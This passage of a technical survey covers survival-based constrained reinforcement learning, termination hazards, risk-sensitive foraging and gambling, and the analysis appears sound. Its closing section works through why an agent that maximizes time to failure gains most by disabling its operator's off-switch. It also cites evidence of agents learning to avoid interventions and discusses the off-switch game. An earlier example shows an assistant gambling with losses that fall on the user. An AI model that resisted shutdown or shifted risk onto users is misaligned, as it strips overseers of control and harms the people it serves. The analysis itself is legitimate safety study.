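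Ending runs early limits how much of the environment the agent sees. In a maze lined with lava, an untrained agent soon touches the lava, so nearly all its experience comes from near the start. Sun and colleagues address this with a recurrent network that summarizes recent experience and helps the policy generalize to unfamiliar states. In their experiments they usually stopped the run at any violation, which is a stricter rule than the budget. They note that this fails in some tasks where a small amount of cost is unavoidable.

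### When someone else ends the episode

Sometimes a person decides when to stop, and the agent does not know why. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who becomes more likely to end a car ride as irritations add up. If G is the total cost so far, the chance of termination at the next step is

1/(1 + e^(−(G − b)))

where b sets the passenger's patience. With b = 5, the hazard is 0.7% per step for a driver who has caused no irritation and 50% once G reaches 5. A violation here raises the hazard at every later step, whereas a continuation probability applies only to the step where the violation occurs.

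The agent never observes the costs, so it estimates them from both the steps at which rides end and the steps at which they continue, much as censored runs help to estimate a hazard. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action.

The practical method trains three neural networks to predict costs and uses the lowest prediction, which encourages the agent to try actions whose cost is still uncertain. It adds the estimated total cost to the agent's state and replaces the discount factor with the estimated chance of continuing.

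The paper tests the method in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger secretly disliked it when the car collected coins. The method scored 8.7 on average, compared with 5.3 for a standard learner and 5.9 for one that also received a fixed penalty at termination. The paper describes this as double the best standard variant, but 8.7 is only about 50% higher than 5.9. In another version, a model fitted to 512 decisions by five human supervisors determined termination. The method scored 8.3, compared with 4.9 for the standard learner and 7.4 for the one with the fixed penalty.

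Without the variable discount factor, the method's scores fell from 8.7 to 6.9 and from 8.3 to 5.9, although the agent still had the estimated total cost in its state. Penalizing the agent for estimated costs in addition to discounting raised the score with human-style termination to 11.8 but lowered the score in the coin version to 6.0.

### Constraints as Terminations

For robots, the designer usually knows the limits and can measure each violation. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, turn these measurements into a probability of termination δ, so that α = 1 − δ:

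δ = max over constraints i of p_i × min(c_i / c_i^max, 1)

Here c_i is the size of the violation of constraint i, or zero if there is none. The number c_i^max is a running average of the largest violation in recent training data, and p_i is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause.

For example, suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is 2, and p is 0.25. A torque of 4 exceeds the limit by 1, so δ = 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step on. The rule becomes stricter as the robot improves. If training reduces the largest excess to 1, the same violation gives δ = 0.25.

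The maximum keeps violations of several constraints from adding up. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to catching tumbling spacecraft, points out that designers can therefore add constraints without retuning the existing ones. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that only the worst violation counts. The disadvantage is that a robot gains nothing from correcting a mild violation while it commits a worse one.

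Adding the method to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, takes a few lines of code, which multiply each reward by 1 − δ and replace the yes-or-no signal for the end of an episode with δ. Many methods for cumulative-cost constraints instead train an extra network to predict future costs. However, Chane-Sane and colleagues' method has no explicit budget, so the designer sets p_i and finds out afterwards how often the robot violates the limit.

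#### Tests on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small robot, in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p = 1 for knee or body collisions and hard foot impacts, so the worst violations removed all of the robot's future reward. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore first and comply better later. Constraints on walking style applied only on flat ground.

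They compared several methods in simulation on flat ground:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, which penalizes violations in the policy update | 593.2 | 8% |
| End at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |

Robots trained with the last two methods never learned to walk. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so ending the episode at any violation leaves it with no reward to learn from. The second row is for their own version of an existing algorithm, which converged only after they turned two of its constraints into rewards.

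The trained policies then ran on the real robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. With the style constraints active everywhere, the success rate fell to 34.4%, because climbing a platform requires the robot to tilt its body.

Another version made following the commanded speed a constraint instead of a source of reward. Success rose to 90.6%, and the time above the torque limit rose to 1.7%. Most of the improvement came from the sideways stairs, which the first version often would not walk over. Success there increased from 42.5% to 85%.

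*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) trains the same robot to use a depth camera, with a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. The task reward is speed in the commanded direction, which is negative when the robot moves the wrong way, so the method adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and replaces any result still below zero with zero.

On real obstacles, the robot climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of attempts, leapt a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under a barrier every time. In simulation, a version trained without constraints got further along the courses but violated the limits far more often. The constraints covered only the limits the designers had thought of. The policy respected the motors' limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which damaged the batteries.

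Others have since used the same formula for robots that walk and handle objects. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines it with learning from recorded movements. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the approach covers only special cases of constrained learning, but considers these sufficient for most robot control.

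### Stochastic decision horizons

These methods change the reward and the discount factor, but it is not obvious which constrained problem they solve. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues answer this in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Let N be the geometric deadline, and let B be 1 if reward is still accruing at step N and 0 if it has stopped. The problem is to maximize

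E[B r_N] subject to P(B = 1) ≥ q

where q is the required survival probability. The agent collects only the reward at the deadline, and only if it survives that long. By the identity between discounting and random termination, E[B r_N] equals 1 − γ times the total reward with αr and γα. Maximizing that total is therefore the same as maximizing the objective here.

To enforce the constraint, the standard method adds η(P(B = 1) − q) to the objective, where the multiplier η is the price of survival. Because P(B = 1) is the mean of B,

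E[B r_N] + η(P(B = 1) − q) = E[B(r_N + η)] − ηq

The last term is the same for every policy, so the multiplier acts as an alive bonus, a constant added to every reward. If the policy does not survive often enough, the designer raises the bonus. One multiplier is enough even if α combines dozens of limits, whereas separate cumulative-cost constraints would each need their own.

Some rewards already contain such a bonus. If the reward is 1 − f, where f is the effort of moving, the objective is

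E[B(1 − f)] = P(B = 1) − E[Bf]

The agent then has an incentive to survive even with η = 0, and if the resulting policy meets the constraint, the designer does not need to adjust η.

The constraint is weaker than it may look because it averages over deadlines. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to survive the first 300 steps and certain to be terminated at the next has a 95% chance of surviving until the deadline.

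#### When survival determines the cost

Let α = e^(−kc), where k sets how severe violations are, and let G be the total cost up to the deadline. The survival probability is E[e^(−kG)], and the discounted cumulative cost is E[G], again by the identity. Both summarize the distribution of G, but in general neither determines the other.

They do determine each other if G follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m, the integral that produced hyperbolic discounting gives

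P(B = 1) = 1/(1 + km)

A budget of d is then equivalent to requiring a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and a mean cost of 1, the survival probability is 0.50, between the 0.37 and 0.90 of the two policies in the earlier example.

For other distributions, the mean cost can be arbitrarily large at the same survival probability. If the second policy in that example costs 1,000 instead of 10 in its bad runs, its survival probability stays at 0.90 while its mean cost rises from 1 to 100. Survival does limit how often large totals occur. Milosevic and colleagues prove that

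P(G ≥ b) ≤ (1 − P(B = 1))/(1 − e^(−kb))

for any b > 0. With k = 1 and a survival probability of 0.90, at most 10.1% of runs can reach a total cost of 5 by the deadline, but nothing limits how bad those runs are.

A continuation probability α that depends only on the current state and action also cannot enforce a cost budget on each run. Suppose the budget is 1 and a robot can reach the same doorway with an accumulated cost of either 0 or 1. Going through adds 1, which is within the budget only if the accumulated cost was 0, but α is the same in both cases. To enforce the budget, the state would have to include the accumulated cost.

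#### Two learning algorithms

Many learning algorithms penalize the policy for deviating from a reference policy, which keeps its behaviour varied or prevents abrupt changes. Of Milosevic and colleagues' two algorithms, AS-SAC ends this penalty when the reward stops, while VT-MPO continues it. SAC, the standard algorithm on which AS-SAC is based, omits a constant from its penalty because the constant does not affect the best policy. When the penalty can end early, the constant does affect the best policy, just as a constant added to the reward does in tasks that end at failure.

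### Walking with simulated muscles

In their main experiment, Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated humans, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort, with no added bonus. The limits covered walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, joint torques and the share of muscles active at once. Their severity k rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million training steps. Violations never reset the simulator.

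The comparison method, Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), combines the same aims in one reward and adjusts the weight on effort during training. Gait match measures how closely the joint movements and ground forces resemble those of healthy people. The table gives the highest average over three training runs and the step at which it occurred.

| Muscles | VT-MPO gait match | Peak, in steps | EWA gait match | Peak, in steps |
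|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9% | 4 million | 75.8% | 20 million |
| 22 | 70.1% | 31 million | 69.3% | 41 million |
| 90 | 62.9% | 21 million | 64.6% | 90 million |

VT-MPO and EWA are about equally realistic. On the largest model they differ by 1.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs for either method (2.1 points for VT-MPO and 4.7 for EWA).

VT-MPO reached stable walking within 5 to 10 million steps on all three models, with much smaller swings during training. This is better evidence for VT-MPO than its earlier peaks in gait match, which do not show that it learns faster. Neither method trains on gait match, so the score can peak at any time, and it declined after the peak. Milosevic and colleagues did search extensively beforehand for limits that gave the most human-like gait, but the weights in EWA's reward came from a similar search.

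AS-SAC reached a gait match of nearly 90% in successful runs on the smallest model, but its results varied more from run to run, especially on the largest model.

#### Training for survival alone

Milosevic and colleagues also tested whether the effort term reduced survival. They trained two policies on the model with 22 muscles, one on the full reward and the other on survival alone.

| Measure | Full reward | Survival only |
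|---|---|---|
| Survival probability in test runs | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Survival probability predicted by the network | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Size of violations per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |

Without the effort term, survival was about the same, but effort and violations were higher. In principle, a policy that maximizes survival alone survives at least as often as one that also saves effort. The results therefore describe the policies that training found, and a policy with better survival may exist.

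The network's predictions were also about 0.09 too low, so a designer who used them to enforce a required survival probability would raise the bonus more than necessary.

### Where budgets and survival part ways

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated robot tasks with constraints on cumulative cost. Milosevic and colleagues used eight of them, each with a limit of 25 on the mean cost per episode. The table shows average reward after a million steps for six tasks, with the cost in brackets. C-TRPO is designed for cost budgets, and MPO ignores costs.

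| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | C-TRPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 829 (1.3) | 2,779 (0.4) | 1,634 (22.3) | 1,136 (254) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,021 (1.6) | 2,608 (0.2) | 1,363 (17.4) | 8,654 (979) |
| Hopper | 1,293 (0.2) | 681 (3.5) | 1,364 (8.4) | 1,643 (410) |
| PointPush | 1.8 (13.4) | −0.3 (80.7) | 0.2 (25.7) | 6.3 (36.3) |
| PointGoal | 15.6 (59.6) | 25.6 (57.6) | 8.8 (28.8) | 28.0 (56.5) |
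| CarButton | 15.5 (303) | 0.1 (311) | −0.5 (32.1) | 26.0 (250) |

VT-MPO stayed within the cost limit in six of the eight tasks and AS-SAC in five. In the first three tasks, where moving too fast incurs a cost, both stayed far below the limit. AS-SAC still earned more reward than C-TRPO in two of those three.

In CarButton, a car must reach the correct button while avoiding hazards. Both survival methods had higher costs on this task than MPO, which ignores costs. No method in the comparison met the cost limit, though C-TRPO came close, with almost no reward.

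Changing the severity of violations did not help AS-SAC in CarButton. With k = 0.005, its reward was 11.3 and its cost was 232. With k = 0.1, both were zero, and with k = 0.2, the reward was 0.5 and the cost was 143. Training for 3 million steps reduced its cost to 4.0, but its reward was then −1.6. Longer training helped more in PointGoal, where AS-SAC reached a reward of 18.1 at a cost of 23.3.

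Milosevic and colleagues tested whether theory could predict these results by checking how close total costs were to an exponential distribution in each task, using policies trained without constraints. In CarButton, the large totals follow an exponential curve, but the curve implies that only about 21% of runs have any violation by the deadline, whereas a true exponential distribution would require violations in every run. The corresponding figures are 77% for Ant and 81% for HalfCheetah, much closer to 100%.

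The check only weakly predicts which tasks the method will succeed on. In RacecarCircle, the figure is only 0.5%, yet AS-SAC earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. In three other tasks, violations were too rare to draw a conclusion. Milosevic and colleagues claim only that survival does not reliably control the cumulative cost when the distribution has the wrong shape.

### One bit of feedback

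The methods for robots with known limits require a measurement of each violation. *Arrive and Survive*, by Li, Duan and colleagues, instead uses a single bit that records whether the run has failed. In its tasks, the agent must reach a goal and stay there, and any failure, such as a fall or contact with a hazard, ends the run.

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains on states that came later in the same run. When a run fails early, the method has only the few states before the failure and treats them as a complete future. An action that leads to the goal and then to failure can therefore look as good as one that leads to the goal and keeps the agent there.

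The correct value is a product of two factors:

P(surviving to a geometric deadline) × P(being at the goal then, given survival)

Standard contrastive learning leaves out the first factor, the overall survival probability. The new method, Safe-CRL, predicts it with a small network and adds its logarithm to each action's score, so the action with the highest score also has the highest product of the factors. Yoshida's reward instead uses an average of logs.

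A second correction reduces the influence of short runs on training. If a run lasts L steps before failing, its weight is 1 − γ^L. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500.

Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated navigation and walking tasks and reduced friction in the walking tasks to make them harder. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The main baseline, Scaling-CRL, is the same algorithm without the two corrections.

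| Task | Steps at goal, Scaling-CRL | Steps at goal, Safe-CRL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 276.8 | 684.0 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 | 266.4 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 | 474.1 |

Safe-CRL spent more time at the goal and survived longer on average in all twelve tasks, although the gain in time at the goal was small in three of them. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once increased in seven tasks and decreased in five, so the method sometimes trades a slightly lower chance of reaching the goal for longer survival.

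Nearly all of the improvement came from the survival factor. In an experiment with smaller networks on Humanoid Goal, the baseline spent 13.8 steps at the goal. Reweighting short runs alone raised this to 28.3, adding the log of the survival probability alone raised it to 288.7, and doing both raised it to 297.0. An 8-layer version of Safe-CRL matched or beat the 64-layer baseline in every task where Li and colleagues varied the depth. Multiplying the log term by 5 generally made the robot survive longer, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks.

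The baseline cannot account for the reward lost through failure, so the comparison shows the value of accounting for it. It does not show how Safe-CRL compares with methods for cumulative-cost constraints, which need a cost signal that these tasks do not provide. Safe-CRL also cannot learn from a violation that leaves the robot running, because its only feedback is whether the run has ended in failure.

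## How agents that maximize survival behave

Suppose a bird needs 5 units of energy to survive the night and has time for one more feeding choice. One patch gives 1 unit for certain. Another gives 0 or 2 units with equal chance. If the bird holds 3 units, the sure unit leaves it short, so it can survive only by gambling. If it holds 4, the sure unit guarantees survival, while the gamble leaves it short half the time. Both patches give 1 unit on average, so an agent that maximizes mean intake is indifferent between them however much energy it has.

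The bird's attitude to risk changes because energy at nightfall has no value below 5 units and the same value at any level from 5 upwards. The best choice also depends on the time left. With one choice left, a bird holding 3 units should gamble, because the sure unit would leave it with only 4. With two choices left, it can take the sure unit twice and survive for certain, whereas gambling first reduces its chance of survival to 75%.

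### The energy-budget rule

This reasoning applies most to small animals that can starve overnight. Bateson (2002) gives the example of rufous hummingbirds, which weigh 3.5 grams and arrive in the Rocky Mountains when the nights are still freezing. They feed every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn until dusk.

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens modelled a forager that uses one food source for the rest of the day. If the total gain has a normal distribution with mean G and standard deviation σ, a forager with reserves x that needs R units survives with probability

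Φ((x + G − R)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the forager expects to end the day 2 units short, a standard deviation of 1 gives it a 2% chance of survival and a standard deviation of 4 gives it 31%. If it expects to end 2 units above the requirement, the chances are 98% and 69%. Hence the energy-budget rule: when two sources have the same mean, choose the more variable one if expected reserves at dusk are below the requirement, and the less variable one if they are above it.

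Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed in 1982 that the rule still holds if the animal can choose again after each result. Houston and Rosenström (2023), who describe this finding in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, also warn against reading the rule as "gamble whenever reserves are low". An animal that has to survive many nights does better if it doesn't start the next day with very low reserves, so energy beyond tonight's requirement has value too.

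Reproduction can also change how much risk an animal prefers. Suppose surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. A sure option that provides only enough energy to survive is worth 5. A moderate gamble with even odds of bare survival or enough energy to breed is worth 6. A larger gamble with the same mean energy, but even odds of starvation or enough energy to breed, is worth only 3.5. This may explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option of intermediate variability in experiments.

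Experimental support for this prediction is weak. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* lists several studies, most of them by Thomas Caraco and his colleagues from 1980 on, in which animals switched from avoiding variability to preferring it when their energy budget became negative. But in a later count that Houston and Rosenström cite, only 10 of 35 studies that varied the amount of food found the predicted switch.

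Behaviour after a loss is also a problem for the rule. An animal with a negative budget should keep gambling after a loss, because it is now even further behind, but monkeys and people often abandon the risky option. The rule's failures may partly reflect the experimenters' predictions, since an animal's behaviour may suit the environment in which it evolved rather than the laboratory.

A rival explanation is that animals are sensitive to risk because they remember larger rewards with larger errors. It predicts that animals prefer a sure amount of food to an even gamble between two amounts with the same mean, yet rats, pigeons, monkeys and several other species have preferred the gamble. Houston and Rosenström conclude that no simple general account fits the evidence. The rule therefore correctly describes what maximizes survival in the model, but it predicts animal behavior poorly.

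### Bold play

Gamblers face the same problem when they need a fixed sum. Suppose someone has $20, needs $40 by morning and can only bet on red at American roulette, where each bet wins with probability 18/38. Betting all $20 at once succeeds 47% of the time, while betting $1 at a time until reaching $0 or $40 succeeds only 11%.

The casino takes an average of about 5 cents from every dollar staked. The gambler stakes $20 with the single large bet, but an average of about $298 with the small bets, because the gambler bets the same money many times. The small bets therefore lose far more to the casino.

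Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed the general theory in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Bold play means staking everything at each turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. When the odds of an even-money bet are unfavourable, no strategy has a higher chance of reaching the target than bold play. If the odds favour the gambler, caution is better. With a winning probability of 20/38, the $1 bets succeed 89% of the time and the single bet 53%.

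The choice of strategy also depends on the gambler's survival objective. The game lasts 298 bets on average if the gambler bets $1 at a time, but only one bet under bold play. A gambler who wanted to keep playing as long as possible would therefore bet $1 at a time, even though this gives the lowest chance of reaching $40.

### Losses that the agent does not bear

An agent close to failure can also gamble, because failure limits its losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize total reward but must stop when a budget runs out. Each reward adds to or subtracts from the budget, and the agent can never lose more than it has left.

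In one example, the budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction with an AI assistant. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 90% and subtracts 20 otherwise. An extreme answer adds 10 with probability 95% and subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the highest mean change, 7, compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer and 1 for asking.

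Now suppose the budget is 10 and one round remains. The assistant can lose only 10 from either bad outcome, so the means become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, although the user bears the full loss of 100 if it goes wrong. An assistant that maximized survival would ask for more detail, which carries no risk. Unlike the hungry bird, which gambles because it would otherwise die, this assistant gambles because most of the damage falls on someone else.

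With many rounds left, the assistant becomes cautious, because ending the conversation would lose all later rewards. Asking for more detail eleven times raises the budget from 10 to 21 without risk, but gives up roughly 60 units of reward compared with one successful extreme answer followed by normal play. The extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing all later rewards. By this rough estimate, caution is better once the later rounds are worth more than about 1,200, or about 170 rounds at 7 each. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the optimal policy stopped taking the risk at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

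An agent with a large enough budget provably picks the action with the highest mean reward. The results assume the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly.

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome does not change the choice, because the assistant already counts every loss above 10 as 10. A separate penalty for ending the conversation would not make the assistant choose the moderate answer either, because at this budget the moderate answer ends the conversation twice as often as the extreme one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for a safer outcome. In the example, a reward above 9 for asking for more detail would work, but it has to apply only when the budget is low, or the assistant will ask for more detail forever.

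### Survival and utility under bankruptcy

Economists have compared survival with ordinary self-interest directly. In the model of Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, an agent's wealth Y follows

dY = m dt + √v dB

and the agent is bankrupt when Y reaches zero. At each moment the agent chooses the mean m and variance v of its income from a fixed set, and each choice gives some utility. One version of the agent maximizes expected discounted utility until bankruptcy. The other maximizes 1 − E[e^(−δτ)], where δ is the discount rate. This is its chance of outliving a random deadline with a constant hazard rate of δ.

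Dutta proves that the survival maximizer should take the same action at every level of wealth. Under a constant action, an agent with wealth y goes bankrupt before the deadline with probability e^(−λy), where

λ = (m + √(m² + 2δv))/v

and the best action has the largest λ. As the deadline becomes remote, λ approaches 2m/v for any action with positive m, so the agent picks the highest ratio of mean to variance.

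The best action is the same at every level of wealth because an agent with $2 million has to lose the first million and then the second before it goes broke, and each loss is the same problem. More wealth only increases the number of such losses the agent can absorb.

For any given m, a larger v makes λ smaller, so this agent never prefers extra variance for its own sake, even when it is almost bankrupt. The bird gambles because it must reach a threshold by a fixed time, whereas this agent has no threshold to reach and its deadline is always equally far away on average.

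The utility maximizer usually changes its action as it grows richer. If utility is the sum of separate terms for the mean m and the variance v, and the available choices satisfy a further condition, a poorer agent picks a higher mean and a lower variance. If these choices are also less enjoyable, the agent gives up enjoyment when it is poor and takes more as it grows richer.

#### How much safer is the survival maximizer?

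One agent always takes the most enjoyable action, whatever the risk, and another always takes the safest. If the most enjoyable action has m = 2 and v = 4, and the safest has m = 1 and v = 1, then with a very remote deadline the values of λ are 1 and 2. With a starting wealth of 1, the agents' probabilities of bankruptcy are 37% and 14%. With a starting wealth of 5, they are 0.67% and 0.0045%. As starting wealth increases, both probabilities become small, but the ratio of the first to the second keeps growing.

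An agent that maximizes discounted utility has no simple formula, but Dutta bounds its risk. Let F_u be its probability of bankruptcy before the deadline and F_s that of the survival maximizer. Let U_max be the highest utility that any action gives and U_s the utility of the survival maximizer's action, assumed positive. The utility maximizer can earn at most U_max per unit of time before bankruptcy, and it does at least as well as it would by copying the survival maximizer. So

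U_max(1 − F_u) ≥ U_s(1 − F_s)

With φ = U_max/U_s − 1, Dutta's proof derives from this

F_s/F_u ≥ 1/(1 + φe^(λy))

For example, suppose the safest action gives 80% of the highest utility and the survival maximizer has a 10% chance of bankruptcy. The bound then limits the utility maximizer's chance of bankruptcy to 35%. Rearranging the first inequality directly gives a tighter limit of 28%. If the safest action also gives the highest utility, φ is zero and the two agents behave alike. Otherwise, the ratio F_s/F_u tends to zero as initial wealth grows.

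The two objectives lead to more similar behavior as the agent becomes more patient. Dutta considers a person with an uncertain income who decides how much to consume and can go bankrupt. As the discount rate approaches zero, the best consumption at any given level of wealth also approaches zero, but in the standard model without bankruptcy, an equally patient person would consume their average income whenever they could.

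### Doing nothing

A person who consumes nothing in order to stay solvent gets no benefit from the money. Robots trained with a large alive bonus can behave similarly. In Humanoid, a standard simulated walking task, this bonus is 5 points for every step before the robot falls. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort.

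*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* reports that when simulated robots received a bonus for every time step without a fall, random search found policies that made them stand still. A robot has to risk early falls to learn to walk, and the bonus discourages those attempts.

Standing still can also be the best policy, and not only a trap during training. Suppose the bonus is b per step, and walking earns an extra w per step but has a hazard h, while standing is perfectly safe. With a discount factor γ, walking is worth (b + w)/(1 − γ(1 − h)) and standing is worth b/(1 − γ). Walking is better only if

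w > b × hγ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of failure per step while walking, the walking reward w must be at least about as large as the survival bonus for walking to be worthwhile. If the chance of failure falls to 0.1%, w only needs to be about a tenth of the bonus. A reward that makes a skilled robot walk may therefore make standing still the better choice for an unskilled one.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and tested the resulting policies without the bonus. The bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. The walker fell forward when the bonus was too small and stood still when it was too large. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) solved this problem on Humanoid by subtracting the 5-point bonus from the reward at every training step. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method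 for training humanoid robots, keeps a constant survival reward but adds a reward for following movement commands.

A well-known example of inactivity is a program that learned to play Nintendo games from recordings of a person playing. It identified numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise during the recording, then searched for button presses that made them rise further. It played Tetris badly, and just before the last piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. The program had no explicit goal of surviving. Losing probably counted as a setback by its measures of progress, while some counters kept rising during a pause.

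In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused the game for about a thousand frames until its random search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing was useful there because the program could return to play, whereas in Tetris every continuation led to defeat.

An agent that maximizes survival may move to a refuge even when it can do nothing useful for its task there. If the agent in the three-option example earned a task reward only at its starting place, crossing to B would still maximize its expected time to failure, but the agent would earn no more task reward.

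Besides adding a task reward, a designer can discourage inactivity by choosing what to count. Saglam and Byl count a walking robot's steps before a fall, so the robot gains nothing by standing still. Similarly, a car could maximize the hours between accidents by staying parked, but not the miles. The designer can also treat inactivity as a violation. Milosevic and colleagues included walking speed among the limits when they tested training for survival alone.

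### Stability, speed and energy

Even a robot that has to keep moving may give up speed and efficiency for safety. Saglam (2015), in *Tractable Quantification of Metastability for Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, measured this trade-off on a simulated five-part walker. The ground's slope varied randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A gait tuned only for the mean number of steps before a fall lasted about 10,000 steps. Gaits tuned only for speed or only for low energy use on predictable ground lasted fewer than 1.5 steps.

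Saglam then tuned a gait for both speed and energy use, while requiring it to last at least 100 steps on average. This gait was about 50% faster than the most stable one and used 13% less energy per unit of weight and distance, but its mean time to failure was about a hundred times shorter.

Much of this trade-off disappeared when the robot could switch between the two gaits at each step, depending on its posture and the slope ahead. For each step without a fall, the switching policy received a reward of 1 minus a penalty for energy use. It was about as stable as the stable gait and almost as efficient as the efficient one. An efficient gait is dangerous mainly on difficult ground, so the robot can use it elsewhere at little risk.

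In that test, the robot had the exact value of the next slope. In a related test, a policy that switched among five gaits soon did worse than a single fixed gait as errors in the slope measurement grew. Including the errors in the optimization restored most of the benefit of switching.

### When being switched off counts as failure

All these behaviours depend on which event ends the measured time. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trained robots to reach a goal as soon as possible, a four-legged robot ran at full speed, slightly overshot the goal and came back. It succeeded in every run and spent over 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal. Under the same objective, the humanoid described earlier fell on arrival. The Nintendo program sometimes let Mario jump into a pit, probably because losing a life erased little progress and its measures did not include the number of lives.

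Being switched off is the most consequential case. Suppose that at each step a robot has a 0.1% chance of an accident and a 1% chance of being switched off by its operator. If both count as failure, its expected time to failure is about 91 steps. Eliminating accidents would raise this to only 100, but disabling the switch would raise it to 1,000. An agent that maximizes expected time to failure and can interfere with the switch therefore has far more to gain from disabling it than from avoiding accidents. An agent with an ordinary task reward can have the same incentive, as in the earlier example of a robot that earned 1 per step, but for that agent survival is only a means to more reward.

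*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives some direct, small-scale evidence that agents can learn to avoid interruption. Its robot avoided an expert's interruptions by changing how it did its task, not by tampering with a switch.

Leaving switch-off out of the failure set is not enough to solve the problem, because if the model treats a robot that is off as safe forever, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off. A more neutral choice is to treat switch-off as truncation and give the robot the same value as if it had continued. The robot then gains nothing by preventing or causing switch-off. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and may break it if that makes the task easier.

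Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want. Jarne Ornia and colleagues relate their model to the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 5, because the person stops the action only when it is harmful. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, provided the person judges well and the robot's objective is the person's benefit. An agent that maximizes only its own survival gains nothing from the person's judgment, so it has no such reason to accept being switched off.
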